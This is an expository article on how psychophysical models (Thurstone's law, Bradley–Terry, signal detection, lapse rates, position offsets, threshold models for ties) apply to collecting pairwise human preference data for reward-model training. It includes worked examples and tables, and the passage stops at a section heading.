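# What psychophysics teaches about collecting pairwise human preference data for model training

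## How a choice between two answers becomes training data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for adjusting a language model, a program that produces text, so that it gives the kind of answers people prefer. It uses pairwise preference data, which are records of people reading two answers to the same request and picking the better one. Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that measures how differences between physical stimuli become differences in perception. Since the nineteenth century, psychophysicists have asked people to choose between two items, such as which weight is heavier or which light is brighter. Both fields use nearly the same equation for a single choice, but psychophysicists have spent much longer studying how a choice can reflect something other than the two items.

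### From the rater's screen to the trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses one real comparison as its running example. Someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the longer answer. The training record consists of the request, the preferred answer and the rejected one.

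Projects differ in what they show raters. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model. At each turn, the worker chose the more helpful and honest of two replies, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation gave about four comparisons. Workers could also mark the strength of each preference, but the team dropped the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI had about 40 contractors rank four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs.

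The pairs then serve to train a reward model, a model that gives each answer a score. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and r is the score. If both answers have the same score, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer is ahead by 2 it is 0.13, and if the chosen answer is behind by 2 it is 2.13. The difference in scores also has a direct meaning as a prediction: a lead of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that a rater picks the leading answer, and a lead of 2 to 88%. Only differences count. Adding ten points to every score would change nothing.

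In the last step, the language model writes answers to new requests, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because the language model may otherwise produce answers that score well only because of errors in the reward model. No person judges the answers at this stage. If the reward model has learned a rater habit unrelated to quality, that habit affects every score.

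Practice in 2026 is more mixed than this. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs, which is called direct preference optimisation. In mathematics, a program can often check the answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes companies buying human comparisons from specialised vendors, with weekly deliveries over perhaps six weeks and a price of about $500,000 for a small contract. Applications also ask ordinary users to choose between two replies, and other AI models now supply some of the judgments. Nobody outside the leading companies knows the balance between human and AI preferences in their latest models, and Lambert knows of no open model released with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them.

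### Two weights and a curve

In a basic psychophysical experiment, a person lifts two cylinders that look alike and reports which is heavier. This task is called a forced choice because the person must pick one and can't answer "about the same". One cylinder, the standard, always weighs 100 grams. The other, the test cylinder, weighs slightly more, by an amount that changes from trial to trial. After several hundred trials, the experimenter plots how often the person picked the test cylinder at each difference in weight. The percentages below are invented but follow the usual pattern.

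| Extra weight of the test cylinder (grams) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test cylinder picked as heavier | 50% | 63% | 75% | 84% | 91% | 98% |

A smooth curve through these points is the psychometric function, which gives the probability of a response for each difference between two stimuli. The curve rises gradually, with no point at which the difference suddenly becomes noticeable, so the threshold has to be set by convention. It is commonly the difference at which the person is right 75% of the time, here 4 grams. For weights and many other stimuli, the threshold grows roughly in proportion to the starting intensity, which is known as Weber's law. With a standard of 200 grams, this person would need a difference of about 8 grams.

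Bai and colleagues drew a curve of the same kind for their reward models. They sorted pairs by the difference in score and plotted how often workers had chosen the higher-scoring answer. For a model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness, the points lay very close to the logistic curve that the loss assumes. The fit was slightly worse for a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness. This is good evidence that the scores predict choices, at least for answers like those in the training data. But the horizontal axis shows the reward model's own scores, which come from fitting the same kind of choices, and not an independent measurement like the weight of a cylinder on a balance.

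### Sensitivity and criterion

The share of answers a person gets right depends both on how well they can tell things apart and on how readily they give a particular response. Signal detection theory measures the two separately. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* works through an example in which an observer reports whether a faint signal is present. The signal is present on 60 trials, and the observer says "yes" on 47 of them (hits). It is absent on another 60, and the observer says "yes" on 21 of them (false alarms).

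The theory assumes that each trial gives the observer a single quantity of evidence, which fluctuates along a bell curve. A signal shifts the whole curve upwards. The observer says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a boundary, the criterion. Converting the two rates into positions on a standard bell curve gives 0.784 for the hits (78.3%) and −0.385 for the false alarms (35%). The distance between the two curves, measured in units of their spread, is the sensitivity:

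d′ = 0.784 − (−0.385) = 1.169

The criterion lies 0.385 above the centre of the no-signal curve. A neutral observer would put it halfway between the curves, at 0.585, so this observer leans towards "yes". If the same observer becomes stricter and moves the criterion to 1.0, the theory predicts about 34 hits and 10 false alarms. "Yes" answers fall from 68 to about 44, although the observer distinguishes signal from noise exactly as well as before. Observers shift their criteria for ordinary reasons, such as believing that signals are rare or fearing one kind of mistake.

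In a forced choice, each trial presents two items, one of which contains the signal, and the observer picks the one with more evidence. The observer needs no criterion for saying "yes", so psychophysicists often described the method as "bias-free". But as Landy points out, people can still favour "the second one", and experiments show that they often do. Without a position bias, the theory predicts that the observer above will choose correctly 80% of the time. If this observer picks the second item unless the first leads by half a unit of evidence, accuracy falls only to 78%, but the second item is chosen 60% of the time. The bias is therefore hard to detect from accuracy, and the experimenter has to look at the choices by position.

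### Thurstone's law and the Bradley–Terry model

The same reasoning had reached judgments of quality decades earlier. The Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), started from the fact that one person, shown the same pair on different occasions, gives different answers. Each item, Thurstone proposed, produces an impression that varies around a typical value, and the person picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. In full the law is

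S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the typical values of the two items, σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads of their impressions, and r is the correlation between those impressions. x₁₂ is the share of choices won by item 1, converted to a position on the bell curve. The simplest version, Case V, assumes equal spreads and zero correlation. With the common spread as the unit, the law becomes S₁ − S₂ = √2 · x₁₂, which is the rule behind the 80% above. Thurstone applied the law to judgments of "better" and "worse" as well as "heavier" and "lighter", and the examples include handwriting, children's drawings and weights.

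A year later, Thurstone ran what he called a rather severe test. *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928) asked 239 undergraduates to consider all 210 pairings of 21 nationalities and underline the one in each pair they would rather associate with, even if they had to guess. Using one scale value per nationality, Thurstone could recompute the percentages for every pair with an average error of three points. When pairs appeared a second time on the form, the group's percentages changed by about two points. A psychophysical equation could therefore summarise social preferences compactly. The two-point figure is weaker evidence of individual consistency, since students who switched in opposite directions would cancel out.

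The equation that reward models use has a separate origin in chess. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and the psychologist Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about choice in 1959. Each item has a positive strength π, and item i beats item j with probability π(i) / (π(i) + π(j)). This probability is a logistic function of the difference between the logarithms of the two strengths, and that function is the σ in the reward model's loss. Thurstone's version uses the bell curve instead of the logistic curve, and the two usually fit data about equally well.

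Giving each item a single strength is a stronger assumption than the choice of curve. It means that odds multiply, so if raters prefer A to B by three to one and B to C by two to one, they must prefer A to C by six to one, or 86% of the time. There is no reason to expect this when raters attend to accuracy in one pair and to tone in another.

The link to psychophysics was explicit when the method entered modern machine learning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and video games, and cited both Bradley and Terry and the choice rule of Luce and the psychologist Roger Shepard. They also assumed a 10% chance that the person answered at random, because people keep making some errors however large the difference is. The loss that Ouyang and colleagues used has no such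 term. It is a psychophysical model whose only variable is the score gap (the difference between the underlying values of the two answers for the rater), so it also leaves out the position of the answers, differences in sensitivity between raters, differences in how hard items are to judge, and the influence of the pairs a rater has just seen.

### When there is no true weight

A cylinder's weight doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so the experimenter can mark each response right or wrong. The question about the South African president comes close to having a right answer in this sense, but most preference questions don't. Thurstone's scaling still works without a right answer because it derives the values from the choices alone. Thurstone called the scale an artificial construct and said he had no idea what physical reality it might have. Hits and false alarms can't be counted without a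 right answer, because the experimenter has to know on which trials the signal was present.

Many researchers carry over the idea of a true value anyway. For example, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) assume in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* that choices are a noisy view of "underlying truths", and they try to find and correct the wrong labels. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) object in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that there may be no preference to recover. In PRISM, a public collection of ratings, they found that one person had scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The exchange gives a rater nothing to have a preference about. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral reply to the question of whether Kanye was a good role model. That question raises real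 considerations, and the reply can look balanced or evasive depending on which ones the rater thinks of.

These are scores for single answers, not forced choices, and Ghafouri and colleagues picked the examples from cases already known to be inconsistent, so the scores do not show how common the problem is in pairwise data. They accept that the usual model is a reasonable approximation when one answer is clearly better, raters understand the question the same way, and their views are stable. Their objection applies to value-laden and ambiguous requests.

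Without a true value, "error" can still mean something definite, provided one says what the choice is being compared with:

- A rater can be inconsistent with themselves. Showing the same pair to the same person again reveals this.
- A choice can depend on something that should not matter, such as which answer came first. To find out, the collector changes that feature and leaves the content alone. Deciding what should not matter is up to the collector: length is irrelevant to one purpose and part of the quality for another.
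- A choice can conflict with a stated standard. Bai and colleagues told their workers that lying is not helpful, yet the workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work.

Someone who always picks the longer answer will be perfectly consistent but may still fail the other two tests. None of these checks can be run on a typical dataset, which records the request, the two answers and the label (*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, 2026).

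### Noise within a rater, disagreement between raters

Early projects reported agreement between people as a sign of quality. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time, which they called poor. Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% agreement among their training labelers and 77.3% among labelers who had neither gone through the screening test nor produced training data. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree on half the pairs, so all these figures show less agreement than they seem to. They also come from different tasks, and the 63% measures agreement between two groups, while the others measure agreement within one.

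Agreement also depends on the question. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall preference agreed 61.65% of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00% and 66.53% respectively. Some of the disagreement that had looked like carelessness probably came from people weighing the two criteria differently.

If we assume for simplicity that all pairs are equally difficult, two explanations predict the same 72.6% agreement. One is that everyone shares the same preferences, but each person expresses them about 84% of the time and slips at random otherwise. The other is that nobody ever slips, and on every pair about 84% of people truly prefer one answer and 16% the other. Adding more raters who each judge a pair once would not distinguish these explanations. Asking the same people to judge the same pairs again would, because they would often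 contradict themselves under the first explanation and never under the second.

Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* argued that the law could be extended from one observer to many judges giving one answer each, as long as the group was not "split in some curious way". In the study of nationalities, the fit was worst for attitudes towards Jews, with an average error of six points. Fifteen per cent of the students were Jewish and prejudice was common among the rest. Thurstone suspected that the students' opinions formed two clusters, while the model assumed one.

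Suppose half the raters firmly want a short answer to some request and half firmly want a detailed one. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to their pooled choices gives both answers the same score, just as it would if every rater had found them equally good and guessed. More data makes that estimate more precise. That is enough if the raters were guessing, but if they were split, the estimate is still an average of two opposing preferences and describes none of them.

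## A mathematical model of one forced choice

One person can't be divided into two opposing camps, but even a single rater's choices depend on more than the two answers. The full equation for a forced choice between answers A and B adds three quantities to the score gap:

P(choose A) = λ/2 + (1 − λ) · F((gap ± b) / s)

The gap is A's value minus B's, and F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The noise scale s measures how much the rater's impressions vary. The position offset b is a constant bias towards the answer in one position, regardless of its content. Its sign is plus when A is in the favoured position and minus when B is. The lapse rate λ is the share of trials on which the rater's choice does not depend on the answers. With b = 0, λ = 0, s = 1 and a logistic F, the equation reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

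### From noisy impressions to a curve

In Thurstone's account, each answer produces a varying impression and the rater picks the stronger one. Let S_A and S_B be the values of the two answers, and let the errors in the two impressions be independent and follow a bell curve with spread σ. A then wins whenever B's error exceeds A's error by less than S_A − S_B. The difference between two such errors also follows a bell curve, with spread √2 · σ. Therefore

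P(choose A) = Φ((S_A − S_B) / (√2 σ))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Statisticians call this the probit form. It is Thurstone's Case V written as a probability, and √2 · σ is the noise scale s.

The logistic form comes from the same argument with a different error distribution. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives the derivation for reward models: if each answer's error follows a Gumbel distribution, a curve with a longer tail on one side, the difference between two errors follows a logistic curve with the same scale. Once the horizontal axis is stretched by about 1.7, the logistic and probit curves never differ by more than one percentage point. Their predicted error rates differ by a large factor only on very easy pairs (pairs with a large score gap). When the gap is three times the noise scale of the probit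 form, the probit curve predicts that the rater picks the worse answer about once in 740 choices, and the matching logistic curve about once in 165. Few collectors will have enough judgments of such pairs to detect the difference, and lapses would hide it anyway.

Sensitivity is 1/s in this notation. At a gap of 1, a rater with s = 0.5 picks the better answer 88% of the time and a rater with s = 2 picks it 62% of the time. Researchers who simulate raters often write sensitivity as β. The simulated annotators in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) choose correctly with probability σ(β · gap), so they guess randomly when β = 0 and approach perfect accuracy as β grows. The paper uses this model instead of reversing labels at random because psychological work suggests that people confuse similar items more often.

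### Position and inattention

The offset b moves the whole curve sideways. Sports statisticians needed such a term because teams win more often at home and chess players win more often with the white pieces. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) recounts that Davidson and Beaver added it to the Bradley–Terry model in 1977. They multiplied the advantaged competitor's strength by a constant. Since scores are logarithms of strengths, multiplying a strength by e^b adds b to the score. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) notes that multiplying the raw strength, rather than adding to it, has the benefit of making the size of the order effect independent of how strong the competitors are. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) traces its own position coefficient to this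 model.

The same property is also a restriction. The 2025 paper on strength-dependent ties argues that a constant order effect is implausible when competitors range from weak to strong. Similarly, in preference data, the push might be larger for two long answers than for two short ones, because the rater has half forgotten the first long answer by the end of the second. A single b per rater is a first approximation, and fitting b separately for short and long answers would test it.

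Lapses compress the curve vertically but leave it otherwise unchanged, as *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* describes. The rater guesses on a lapse, so half the lapses go to each answer. With a lapse rate of λ, the probability of choosing A therefore stays between λ/2 and 1 − λ/2. *Psychophysical measurements in children* calculates that performance levels off at 97.5% when the lapse rate is 5%.

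A few lapses can badly distort a fit that ignores them. Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, give an example with six blocks of about 50 trials in a visual detection task. The observer makes no mistake in the easiest block until the last trial, then blinks, has to guess and guesses wrong. This one response lowers the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560 if the curve must rise to 100%, whereas a fit that allows for lapses gives a slope of 1.062. A curve that predicts near-certain success gives a failure almost no probability, so the fit flattens the whole curve to raise that probability. Wichmann and Hill concede that the example might look exaggerated, because the easiest block lay far from the others.

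λ and s should not be treated as fixed traits of a person, because they may change with pay. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) proposes that attention takes effort, and that people weigh that effort against the reward for a correct response. In this theory, larger rewards lower the lapse rate and raise sensitivity but barely change the threshold. The paper supports this with simulated responses, not human ones. If the theory is right, estimates of λ and s from a well-paid pilot study won't apply to the same raters on a lower-paid contract.

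### A worked example

Suppose F is logistic with s = 1, b = 0.2 and λ = 0.10, and the true gap is 1. When A has the favoured position, F(1.2) = 0.769. When B has it, F(0.8) = 0.690. The average over both orders is 0.729. Multiplying by 0.9 and adding 0.05 gives 0.706, so the rater chooses A about 71% of the time. A plain Bradley–Terry fit, which has no terms for offsets or lapses, estimates the gap from this percentage as log(0.706 / 0.294) = 0.88. The same steps give the following results for other gaps.

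| True gap | Picks A when A has the favoured position | Picks A when B has it | Average | Gap from a plain Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.5% | 45.5% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 1 | 74.2% | 67.1% | 70.6% | 0.88 |
| 2 | 86.0% | 82.2% | 84.1% | 1.67 |
| 4 | 93.7% | 93.0% | 93.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 2.94 |

A gap of 1 shrinks by 12% and a gap of 4 shrinks by 34%. Large gaps shrink most because the probability of choosing A cannot exceed 0.95, however much better A is, and 0.95 corresponds to a fitted gap of 2.94. Lapses cause nearly all of the shrinkage here. The fitted gaps would be 0.89 and 2.65 with lapses alone, and 0.99 and 3.98 with the offset alone.

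The fitted gaps are also inconsistent. If five answers are spaced exactly 1 apart in quality, comparing neighbours gives four gaps of 0.88, which add up to 3.51, but comparing the best answer directly with the worst gives 2.64. A reward model has to assign each answer one score, so its gap between the best and worst answers falls somewhere between these two values, depending on how many neighbouring and distant pairs the dataset contains. Two collectors with identical raters and answers could end up with different scores because they chose different pairs.

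None of this changes the order of the five answers, but it does change how much better the best one appears. If very good answers score too little above the others, then in the last step of training the penalty for moving away from the starting model counts against them more than the raters' preferences justify.

### Which data reveal which term

Estimating the offset b requires varying the order of the answers. If A always comes first, as when a collector always puts the newer model's answer on the left, a gap of 1 with an offset of 0.2 predicts the same choices as a gap of 1.2 with no offset. Randomising the order makes it possible to estimate b from many pairs together, and showing one pair repeatedly in both orders gives an estimate for that pair. The estimate for one pair uses the log-odds in each order, which are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing A to the probability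 of choosing B. Without lapses, half the difference between the two log-odds is b/s, and half their sum is gap/s. In the example above, the log-odds are 1.05 and 0.71, which give an offset of 0.17 and a gap of 0.88. Both are a little too small because the example includes lapses.

None of this works unless the records keep the order of the answers on the screen. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *OSCAR* that relabelling the preferred answer as "A" erases the information about position. A file with one column for chosen answers and one for rejected answers loses the same information.

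Lapses are noticeable only on easy pairs, where the score gap is large. When the gap is small, a rater with λ = 0.10 is almost indistinguishable from one who never lapses but has slightly lower sensitivity. Leaving out the offset, at a gap of 1 the rater who lapses chooses the better answer 70.8% of the time, and a rater who never lapses and has a sensitivity of 0.9 chooses it 71.1% of the time. At a gap of 4, the figures are 93.4% and 97.3%.

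Collecting more trials does little to pin down the lapse rate if none of them are easy. *Oh, that pesky lapse rate*, from the makers of the Palamedes Toolbox, simulated 3,000 trials for an observer who never lapsed, using five stimulus levels at which the observer was right between about 60% and 85% of the time. Curves with ceilings of 100%, 93% and 90% fitted the results about equally well. After the 3,000 trials, the estimate of the lapse rate was barely more certain than the analysis's starting assumption. The estimates of threshold and sensitivity were also poor, because a change in the ceiling could compensate for a change in either.

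This qualifies the advice of Wichmann and Hill, who wrote that letting the fit choose the lapse rate was enough to remove the bias. The psychologist Prins repeated their simulations in 2012 but could not reproduce that result, and found systematic errors in both thresholds and slopes. The makers of the Palamedes Toolbox recommend spending some trials on stimuli so strong that any mistake must be a lapse. They also suggest estimating a single lapse rate across several conditions, or letting data from other observers inform each person's estimate.

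For preference data, an easy comparison might pair a competent answer with a reply to a different request. If a reward model scores one response 4 points above the other, the gap may come from the model's mistakes, and a rater who disagrees may be fully attentive. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* cautions that even in laboratory tasks, mistakes on the easiest stimuli in the experiment can come from low sensitivity or from a range that doesn't include easy enough stimuli. Mistakes count as lapses only if they persist however easy the stimuli become.

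Repeated pairs offer another check. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe each annotator by the share of pairs they read attentively, which is 1 − λ, and propose monitoring annotators by their consistency with themselves. Suppose an attentive rater would choose A with probability p each time. If lapses strike independently, the rater gives the same answer on two showings with probability

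½ + 2(1 − λ)²(p − ½)²

For p = 0.95, consistency is 90.5% without lapses and 82.8% with λ = 0.10. For p = 0.5, it is 50% with or without lapses, so repeating close pairs doesn't measure attention either.

No choice of pairs can determine the noise scale s by itself, because doubling every value, the offset and s together leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Choices determine s only relative to the scale of the scores, so the analyst has to fix one of them by convention. Standard reward models implicitly set s = 1, which expresses scores in units of the noise. A score gap of 2 may therefore represent a different underlying difference in a dataset from careful raters than in one from careless raters. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the rewards to an average of zero and a constant spread before training on them. If several raters judge on a common scale and the records identify who made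 each choice, the analyst can set one person's s to 1 and estimate everyone else's relative to it.

Without rater identifiers, differences in sensitivity can look like lapses. If one rater has s = 0.5, another has s = 2, and neither ever lapses, their pooled choices give a fitted gap of 1.11 for a true gap of 1 but only 2.76 for a true gap of 4. At a gap of 4, the more sensitive rater almost never makes a mistake, while the other still makes some. An analyst who saw only the pooled percentages could easily conclude that both raters were inattentive.

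### What averaging over both orders leaves behind

Counterbalancing means showing pairs equally often in both orders. This cancels the direction of the offset, so two equally good answers each win half the time when averaged over the two orders. But the averaged curve is flatter than the rater's own. A rater with a strong position habit picks the same position in both orders for many pairs, and each of those pairs contributes one vote for A and one for B. In the totals, this looks like a rater who can't tell the answers apart.

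Liu, Liu and colleagues give the size of the effect for a logistic curve. Let D be the share of first choices minus the share of second choices when the answers are equally good. In the notation used here, D = tanh(b / 2s). Near a gap of zero, averaging multiplies the apparent sensitivity by 1 − D². The loss of sensitivity is 1% for the rater in the worked example, 4% for a rater who picks the first of two equal answers 60% of the time, and 64% for one who picks the first 90% of the time.

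Liu and colleagues tested the formula on AI models that judge other models' answers. They could make the comparison for 15 of the 18 judges in one dataset. They estimated the position effect and the answer scores on one set of questions, then fitted each judge's sensitivity on separate questions, with and without the position term. The observed loss of sensitivity closely followed 1 − D², with a correlation of 0.99 between the logarithms. When choices were averaged over swapped orders, the median judge kept 93% of the sensitivity estimated by the position-adjusted fit, but Llama-4-Scout kept only 54%. The size of the position effect in these judges is little guide to its size in people, but the loss of sensitivity follows mathematically for anyone who chooses by the same equation.

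The remedy is to counterbalance and also to include b in the fit. Counterbalancing alone reduces the harm from small offsets, because the remaining error grows with the square of b rather than with b itself. But the balance has to hold for each rater and each comparison, which equal totals across the whole dataset don't guarantee. The position term is especially important when a collector screens raters by fitted sensitivity. On three of the four datasets that Liu and colleagues analysed, including it changed which judges were among the three least sensitive. Without it, a collector may dismiss a rater who tells good answers from bad ones well but has a strong habit of clicking on the left.

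### Random answers and reversed answers

Reward-learning researchers began modeling lapses early, but not consistently. Christiano and colleagues fixed λ at 0.10 instead of estimating it. When a rater rejects an answer whose reward is 8 higher than the other's, the ordinary reward-model loss is about 8. If the model assumes a 10% chance of a random response, the loss can't exceed 3.0, so a single accidental click has much less influence.

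*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) later tested whether such a term improves predictions of 1,812 human preferences, with the probability of a random response fitted to the data. The term did not help. For the model closest to the one Christiano and colleagues used, the average loss on unseen choices was 0.620 with or without it, compared with 0.693 for guessing. These raters may have rarely lapsed. But a loss so close to guessing also suggests that the model seldom made confident predictions, and lapses are hard to detect without them, so the result is weak evidence about datasets with many easy pairs.

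Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built simulated raters to find out which imperfections hurt training. All of them judged short clips of simulated robots by a known reward. One rater was perfect, and each of the others had a single fault:

- One followed the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, so that close pairs produced many errors.
- One reversed 10% of its choices, whatever the gap.
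- One skipped pairs in which neither clip showed enough of the desired behaviour.
- One declared a tie when the two rewards were close (a later section takes up ties and their thresholds).
- One gave more weight to the end of each clip.

Lee and colleagues ran two learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two manipulation tasks. The algorithms performed fairly well with the simulated raters who skipped pairs or declared ties, and on a hard walking task they did better with those raters than with the perfect one. Performance often fell sharply with the rater who reversed choices and the rater who erred on close pairs. None of the raters had a position offset, so the benchmark didn't measure its effect.

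The 10% in *B-Pref* is not the 10% of Christiano and colleagues. A lapse produces a random answer, which by luck agrees half the time with the choice the rater would have made. A flip produces the opposite of that choice every time. If a share ε of choices are flips, then

P(choose A) = (1 − ε)F + ε(1 − F) = ε + (1 − 2ε)F

With ε = λ/2, this is the equation for lapses, so a 10% lapse rate is equivalent to a 5% reversal rate. Wichmann and Hill instead use λ for the distance between the ceiling and 100%, which is half the λ used here. They capped their λ at 0.06 and wrote that an observer who truly exceeded this limit needed "extra encouragement, or possibly replacement".

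| Source | Quantity stated | Equivalent lapse rate | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, assumed | 10% random answers | 10% | 95% |
| Wichmann and Hill, upper limit | 6% lost at the ceiling | 12% | 94% |
| Lee and colleagues, simulated rater | 10% reversed answers | 20% | 90% |

Since the equations match, single choices can't show whether a rater was guessing or clicking on the wrong answer. The difference still matters because guessing calls for shorter sessions or better pay, while wrong clicks may call for clearer buttons. A rater who guesses on every trial also provides no information, but if a rater reverses every choice, perhaps after misreading the instructions, flipping the labels recovers all the information.

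Inattentive raters may also guess unevenly, for example by always clicking on the left. The equation above assumes even guesses, but showing easy pairs in both orders can test this. In the worked example, b has almost no effect at a gap of 8, so if the rater clicked left on every lapse, the better answer would win almost 100% of the time when shown on the left and 90% when shown on the right.

Later methods estimate unreliability for each annotator or each label. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) compares two models of an annotator. In the first, used by the earlier method Crowd-BT, the annotator reports the opposite of the modelled choice at a fixed rate. In the second, the score gap is multiplied by a coefficient for each annotator, much like 1/s except that it can be negative. The fixed rate limits how reliable an annotator can be on easy pairs, while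 the coefficient does not. Negative coefficients also make it possible to learn from an annotator who is consistently contrary. However, reversing the sign of every score and every coefficient changes no prediction, so the choices alone can't be used to determine which version is right. Hosseini and colleagues therefore have to assume that most annotators are reliable. When that was true in their synthetic experiments, the method found the right direction about 99% of the time.

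Another approach gives more weight to raters who agree with the others more often. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) tested this on simulated crowds of 7, 11 or 15 raters, most with error rates between 15% and 40%, who all judged the same pairs. The combined labels were usually more accurate than a majority vote when error rates varied widely. The method assumes that raters make mistakes independently, which is false if they share a habit such as favouring the first answer.

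People who share a criterion, like people who share a habit, disagree with each other less often than they would if their errors were independent. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to choose between crystals using diagrams of their electronic structure. A fit that allowed for reversed labels estimated that about 5% of the 3,504 training labels were reversed, yet 21% of the votes collected with those labels disagreed with a standard numerical score. In a separate test, ten experts judged the same 200 pairs of crystals. If two people each depart from the score at random on 21% of pairs, they should disagree with each other on 33%. When the same calculation was done with each expert's own error rate, 44 of the 45 pairs of experts disagreed less than predicted. Okabe and colleagues note that this count does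 not prove a common criterion by itself, and they relied on a further analysis that accounted for the difficulty of each comparison. They concluded that the experts valued something the score missed, and treating every departure from the score as an error would have removed that knowledge from the data.

### When some answers are harder to judge

So far every answer has had the same amount of noise. Thurstone's full law allows each item its own spread. If the impressions of A and B are uncorrelated, the noise scale for the pair is √(σ_A² + σ_B²).

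The amount of noise often differs between laboratory stimuli. Landy notes that one explanation of Weber's law is that the noise grows roughly in proportion to the intensity of the stimulus. Among model outputs, a rater's impression of a one-line factual reply probably varies less than their impression of three pages of code that they can't run.

Unequal noise can make a reward model rank answers wrongly, even when raters choose the better answer in every pair more often than not. Suppose X, Y and Z have true values of 0, 1 and 1.2. X and Y are easy to judge, with σ = 0.5, and Z is hard to judge, with σ = 2. Raters then choose Y over X 92% of the time, Z over X 72% of the time, and Z over Y 54% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons scores X at 0, Y at 1.62 and Z at 1.43. Z comes second, although it is the best answer and wins both of its comparisons,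 because the model assumes the same noise in every pair and so attributes Z's narrower win over X to a smaller difference in value.

Estimating a separate σ for every answer would take many comparisons of each one, and preference datasets usually have only a few. A collector could instead let the noise depend on features such as length or subject, and have raters judge some pairs repeatedly within each category. Even simpler models can fail when they score each answer separately. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) notes that an ordinary Bradley–Terry or Thurstone fit can produce an infinite score, for example when one answer wins every comparison. Reward models reduce this problem by learning from many similar answers at once, but they don't learn from this which kinds of answer are hard to judge.

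## Ties, degrees of preference and moving boundaries

A forced choice doesn't show whether a rater finds one answer far better or can barely tell the two apart. Many projects want to know this, so they let raters answer "about equal" or ask how much better the chosen answer is. The responses then also depend on how large a difference each rater has to feel before using each label.

### From a felt difference to a label

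In the threshold model, the rater feels some difference between A and B on each trial, equal to the score gap plus noise. Boundaries divide the rater's inner scale into intervals, and the label depends on the interval in which the felt difference falls. Each boundary is a criterion in the sense of signal detection theory. Five labels, from "A much better" to "B much better", need four boundaries. If these lie at −c₂, −c₁, c₁ and c₂, and the noise is logistic with s = 1, then

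P(A much better) = σ(gap − c₂)

P(A slightly or much better) = σ(gap − c₁)

P(B slightly or much better) = σ(−gap − c₁)

P(B much better) = σ(−gap − c₂)

and "about equal" takes what is left. Statisticians call this the ordered logit model. A forced choice is the special case with a single boundary at zero.

Suppose two raters would give every answer the same score and have the same noise. Rater 1 says "slightly better" from a felt difference of 0.25 and "much better" from 1.5. Rater 2 waits until 1 and 3. When both feel a difference of 2, rater 1 answers "much better" and rater 2 "slightly better". When both feel 0.6, rater 1 answers "slightly better" and rater 2 "about equal". For a pair with a score gap of 1, the model predicts these labels:

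| | A much better | A slightly better | About equal | B slightly better | B much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 38% | 30% | 10% | 15% | 8% |
| Rater 2 | 12% | 38% | 38% | 10% | 2% |

In a forced choice, both raters would pick A 73% of the time. Rater 2 would need a gap of 2.5 to say "A much better" as often as rater 1 does at a gap of 1.

Low boundaries and high noise both produce many strong labels, but high noise gives more of them to the weaker answer. In this example, a rater with twice the noise and c₂ = 2 would say "A much better" 38% of the time, the same as rater 1, but would say "B much better" 18% of the time, compared with 8% for rater 1. Moving all four boundaries the same distance in the same direction favours the answer in one position, exactly as the position offset b does.

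### Two rules for ties

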